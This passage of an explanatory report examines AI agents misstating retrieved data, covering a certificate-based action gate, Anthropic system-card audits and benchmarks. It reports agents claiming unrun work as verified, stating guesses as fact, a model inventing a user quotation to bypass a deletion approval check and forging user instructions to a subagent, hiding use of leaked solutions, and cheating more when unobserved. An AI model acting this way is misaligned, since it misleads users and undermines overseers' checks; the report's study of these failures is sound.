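A wrong value can do more damage when the agent acts on it, for example if a misread bank account number ends up in a payment. Agents often have to copy data from one tool's result into the next tool's arguments, and Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* warns that copying errors may become more likely with large documents or complex data.

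*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) treats this as a security problem. Before an agent pays an invoice, certain conditions must hold, for instance that the recipient is the right supplier. If the agent relies only on the model's output to confirm them, an error can authorise the payment. An attacker can then use a web page or document that makes the model misidentify the supplier, without planting a command such as "send the money here". A filter that looks for malicious commands would not catch this. The model can also make the same mistake with no attacker involved.

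Their system requires evidence from outside the model and never counts the model's own statements. Each type of action has a list of conditions. To send an email, for example, the agent needs a trusted recipient, a message that matches the user's intent and a permitted attachment. Separate programs read the page's code, recognise text in the image and inspect the labels that software provides for screen readers. They issue certificates that record what they found, where, and whether the source is trusted. A fixed gate allows the action only if certificates cover every condition. It asks the user if the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and it blocks the action if the evidence conflicts or lacks a required source.

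Zhang and colleagues bound the chance that the gate wrongly allows an action because of an unsupported claim:

Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the chance that the list omits a necessary condition, δ_impl is the chance that a software fault bypasses the gate, and ε_p is the chance that a checker certifies an unsupported condition *p*. For a payment whose recipient and amount are both unsupported, the bound is 4.5% if each checker has a 1% error rate, the chance of a missing condition is 2% and the chance of a bypass is 0.5%.

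In an audit of 500 tasks, the model made 1,103 unsupported claims on which the safety of an action depended. All of them led to unsafe actions in an agent without defences, 547 when the prompt warned the model to be careful, and none with the gate. The first and last results follow largely from the set-up, because the undefended agent had nothing to stop an action and the gate blocks anything uncertified. The result with the warning is more informative because it tests relying on the model's care. Using another model as the gate also worked badly, with five versions of a GPT-5.4 judge approving between 79% and 99% of unsafe actions.

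The checkers and the lists of conditions are now the weak points. Before the team strengthened the checkers, 15% of 1,500 attacks on them got an action past the gate. After four repairs, none of 1,700 did. In a separate stress test, however, 428 of 600 attacks through a page's hidden metadata still fooled the parser. When GPT-5.4 drafted the conditions for twelve new tools, it found only 46% of the conditions experts had defined. Further testing and an expert's review supplied the rest.

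An airline could require a certificate that the flight number in a booking call appears in the search results for that leg and date. The gate would then block both the invented XA 590 and a booking of XA 587 for 3 May. But the gate checks only tool calls. If the agent wrongly tells a traveller that XA 587 leaves at 8:15 and the traveller books by telephone, the gate never checks that time.

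## Frontier models: missing tools and invented results in daily use

An airline can add a check before its booking tool runs, but the model still writes everything the traveller reads. In short conversations, strong models now seldom misstate the data they retrieve. GPT-5 did so in 1–3% of its τ-bench conversations. Some of the evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's 2026 cards are useful because they combine staged tests with counts from its staff's daily work.

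These cards cover Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has extra safeguards against misuse, while Mythos goes to vetted organisations with some of those safeguards lifted. Version 5 came out in June 2026 and version 5.1 in September. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

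### Requests for things that are not there

A traveller may ask the airline's agent to check an attached itinerary but forget to attach it, or ask for a seat map that the agent has no tool to fetch. The agent should say that the itinerary or the tool is missing. If it comments on the missing itinerary anyway, it is fabricating the contents.

Anthropic calls this "input hallucination" and distinguishes it from getting facts about the world wrong. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 defines the term as making up or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages, so it also covers mix-ups and serious copying errors. Anthropic tested the two kinds of error separately in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of that model's system card.

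To measure it, Anthropic ran an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. In each session, an investigator model played the user and could either invent tools and write their results or connect the model under test to real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then scored the session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, on a scale up to 10.

Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models, and it claimed less often to have finished tasks it hadn't. The judge's scores can only be used to compare models, not as error rates, because it scores nearly every session for every behaviour. The average for input hallucination therefore includes many sessions in which there was little to misread.

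The judge was Mythos 5, which is closely related to the models it graded. Anthropic tests its models for favouritism by having them grade the same bad transcript twice, once labelled as Claude's work and once as another developer's. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards Claude, of only 0.1 points out of 10. Favouritism therefore probably didn't make Mythos 5 lenient, though it could still miss the same errors that related models make.

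A model can also improve on its predecessor and still have a high error rate under harder conditions. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination. Yet in a test by Zhu, Xie and colleagues that included pressure from users, about a third of Sonnet 5's replies falsely claimed success.

Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. The drop came from cases where the developer's prompt steered it towards a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked. Anthropic reports that the model identified the claim as false in its reasoning but went along because the request seemed low-harm. An agent that gets better at reading its data can therefore still state a falsehood if its instructions steer it towards one.

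*CAR-bench* (2026), a benchmark for in-car voice assistants, tests more directly how assistants handle missing tools and data. Some tasks remove a tool or information that the driver's request depends on, so the assistant can succeed only by admitting that it can't fulfill the request. Frontier models often made something up instead. These tasks resemble TravelBench's unsolvable requests.

### What staff found in 886 everyday uses

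Staged tests give little idea of how often ordinary users run into these errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has some figures from daily work, based on 886 uses of a nearly final version of the model in Anthropic's own research and engineering. The figures were meant to show where the model falls short of a competent human researcher, as part of an assessment of whether it could replace Anthropic's research staff.

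Claude did the first screening. One prompt asked for clear problems that looked fixable, and another for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would raise colleagues' eyebrows. Anthropic then grouped the problems into clusters and published an example from each of five:

| Cluster | Uses, of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
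| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details that it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

The first, second and last rows cover statements that the model's data did not support. If no use appears in more than one cluster, these rows total 60 uses, or nearly 7%. Outright invention was much rarer than unchecked guessing, but with only three cases, its true rate could be from under 0.1% to about 1%.

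In the published example of a guess, an employee had just launched a change to a live system and asked Claude to watch it. Claude searched for one type of error, found none, and reported no error movement at all. About an hour later, it still saw no reason to reverse the change, but 77,000 errors had built up under other names. Claude then estimated that the incident had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, when the number was closer to a million.

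The search correctly returned zero, but Claude's conclusion extended to errors it had never searched for. The LOCA-bench agent that read only part of a shop's catalogue made the same mistake.

Claude also blamed the change for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the launch. The claim came from a subagent, another instance of Claude assigned part of the investigation, and Claude passed it on without comparing the times. It corrected itself only after the user found the alert odd.

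In the example of falsely verified work, an employee asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude checked the new workflow's structure and data types and simulated some of its permissions, but never ran it. It reported the workflow as "verified end-to-end". The employee ran it straight away and got an error.

In the third example, Claude was helping to look for bugs in a system that stored customers' passwords and access keys. It suspected that keys with the same name could collide, and opened a test session to check. It did nothing in that session, yet its report warned that one customer's requests could go through with another customer's keys. When the user asked whether there was any proof, Claude looked up the session and found no activity in it.

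Claude had easy access to the data that contradicted both errors. It checked the log in this last case as soon as someone asked, and the times that ruled out the alert were already available.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The cluster counts failures to check, and not all of its 41 cases are false statements, because a guess can turn out to be right. The screening probably missed some errors, though, because Claude could only flag what the transcript revealed. A production incident, a crashed program and a sceptical colleague exposed the mistakes in the three examples. If the user had accepted the warning about colliding keys, the transcript would have held far fewer clues.

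Another part of the same card suggests that milder cases are common. Anthropic published a few sessions chosen to show typical use, which a model had graded near the median for value. In one of them, an engineer had Claude translate a set of test prompts and prepare the code for review. Claude said that night's run had verified the code, although it had changed the code after the run. The engineer had to push Claude to run the final version. One session can't establish how often this happens.

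Anthropic's engineers also differ from most people who rely on agents, because they know the systems they ask about and can often check a result by running it themselves. A traveller who is told that a refund has gone through can't confirm it until the bank statement arrives.

The card for version 5.1 reports a much lower rate for a similar error. Anthropic looked for final reports that contradicted what the model had done in episodes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. In environments that the models shared, the rates were 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

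The 1.8% from daily work is ten times the last of these figures, but the two counts differ in method, tasks and model. Anthropic built the training classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so it doesn't count doubtful cases. Training tasks also differ from a colleague's open-ended request, and Mythos 5.1 is newer than the model in the 886 uses. The training figures are better evidence that false reports are becoming rarer than of how often a user will encounter one.

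A model's report can also be true but leave out something important. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the project's files, and Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The solution may be good, so this isn't a data mismatch, but a reader would wrongly take it as the model's own work.

The situations that Anthropic says its audit covers poorly include very long sessions and work shared between several models. Both occurred in one of the failures from daily use, the failed monitoring of the live system, which ran to more than 480 turns and included an error from a subagent.

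### Words the user never wrote

An invented input does the most harm when it authorises an action. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its internal traffic found such a case with Fable 5.1. A deletion would free computing power that an experiment needed, but a safety check required the user's explicit approval first. Fable invented a quotation in which the user asked to bypass the check.

The check accepted the model's own statement as evidence of what the user wanted, a flaw that Zhang, Zheng and Yang's gate is designed to avoid. Software could have compared the quotation with the user's messages, which were all in the conversation.

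In another case, a subagent refused to post a code review because it had no direct order from a person. Fable then started a new subagent, wrote its instructions in the user's name, and told it that the user had written the review personally. The user had typed only "post". A separate safeguard blocked the command.

Anthropic reports that the broader group of cases in which Fable worked around such controls made up under 0.01% of monitored completions. This percentage can't be compared with the 4.6% from the 886 uses, because a completion is a single model output and one use can involve hundreds of them.

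The monitoring also found stranger errors, in under 0.001% of completions. In one case, Fable was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. In a few other cases, it got the ending of an internal resource's web address wrong. This error is similar to XA 214 turning into XA 241, and shows that even the newest models occasionally miscopy short strings.

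### Signs that a model knew

Sethi and colleagues could not tell whether their agent had any internal representation of the fact that it had no value to report. Anthropic has looked inside a model for signs of what it represents while it makes something up. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the numbers active inside a model at one point in a text into a description in words. An investigator model then compared the descriptions with what the model had written.

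In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 was helping to write a browser game in a chat where it had no tool for running code. It wrote two strategies for the computer opponent and added that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had not run either one. The descriptions at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

This suggests that the model's internal state contained the information needed to avoid the false claim. In such cases the model can detect that a result is missing, so an instruction that gives it an acceptable way to report this might be enough to prevent such claims.

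In other findings, by contrast, the model took a consequential action the user had not requested, while its internal state represented the user as having approved it. If those descriptions are right, the model had lost track of what the user wrote, and asking it to be honest would do little good.

Neither group shows how common each kind is. Anthropic applied the method mainly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A model generated the descriptions, so they could be wrong about what the numbers mean.

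### Training for reasoning as a possible cause

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026), an ACL conference paper, proposes that training models to reason makes them more likely to hallucinate tools. In one of its two tests, the model gets a request that needs a tool but has no tools. In the other, it has only irrelevant ones, as if the airline's agent were asked for a return flight but could only look up the weather. The model should say that it can't help, and it fails if it calls an imaginary tool or uses an irrelevant one.

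As reinforcement learning improved the models' reasoning, their rate of tool hallucination rose along with their task scores. It rose even when they trained on mathematics without tools, so they were not simply picking up a habit of calling tools. The rate also rose when the models learned to reason from worked examples, and when they merely switched from answering directly to thinking step by step.

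Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing may help explain this. A mathematics problem in training always has an answer, and the training rewards the model for producing one but not for identifying a problem that can't be solved with what it has.

In the paper, instructions in the prompt and further training on pairs of good and bad responses both reduced hallucination, but the models also became less useful on tasks where the right tool was available.

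These experiments used small open models, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. Anthropic's newer models reason better than Opus 4.6 did, yet their final reports contradicted their actions less often on the shared training tasks. This suggests that developers can improve reasoning without making false reports more frequent, perhaps because the rest of the training discourages such reports. It doesn't refute the paper, because misreporting an action is a different error from calling an imaginary tool.

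An imaginary tool call misleads the user only if the model also makes up a result for it, as the Claude model did with its browser game.

### Checking a report against the log

For long tasks, Anthropic's developer guide recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim against a tool result before it reports progress. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

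The instruction should work well for the warning about colliding keys, because no result supported it. It would probably do less for the claim that the live system had no errors, which rested on a real but too narrow search. Kraishan's similar instruction did not help with plausible wrong values either.

An outside test of Fable 5.2 found the kind of mismatch that such an audit should catch. Two days after the model's release, peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* on running it through an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable seemed to cheat on almost none of them. The automated graders had flagged some runs, but Fable's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the graders were wrong. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in Fable's descriptions of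 its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the differences changed what the solutions did.

Even with those runs included, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of cases on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The episode still shows that a reader who relies on an agent's summary can miss an error visible in the file.

peralice also tried adding one line to a task to tell the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. If misreporting responds in the same way, staged tests will make the newest models look more reliable than they are in daily use. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a single task and concerns shortcuts, and peralice describes all the results as very tentative.

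### Why the best-known "hallucination rate" measures something else

The figure that most often appears beside new models comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The model answers factual questions from memory, without a search tool or any documents. Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. With W wrong answers and A abstentions, the hallucination rate is

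rate = W / (W + A)

or the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed.

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate can be misleading even about factual knowledge. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 4 has a rate of 60%. A model that gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 48 has a rate of 20%, although it gave twice as many wrong answers.

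The test also gives the model no tool results to misreport. A model can improve on one kind of error while getting worse on the other. On AA-Omniscience, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers, but in the audit it misrepresented its files and tool outputs less.

Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Models that guess readily may also do so as agents when a search returns nothing. Opus 5.5, for example, seldom declined to answer in Chandradevan and colleagues' test. But the rates don't show which of these models would correctly copy a departure time from a row in its context.
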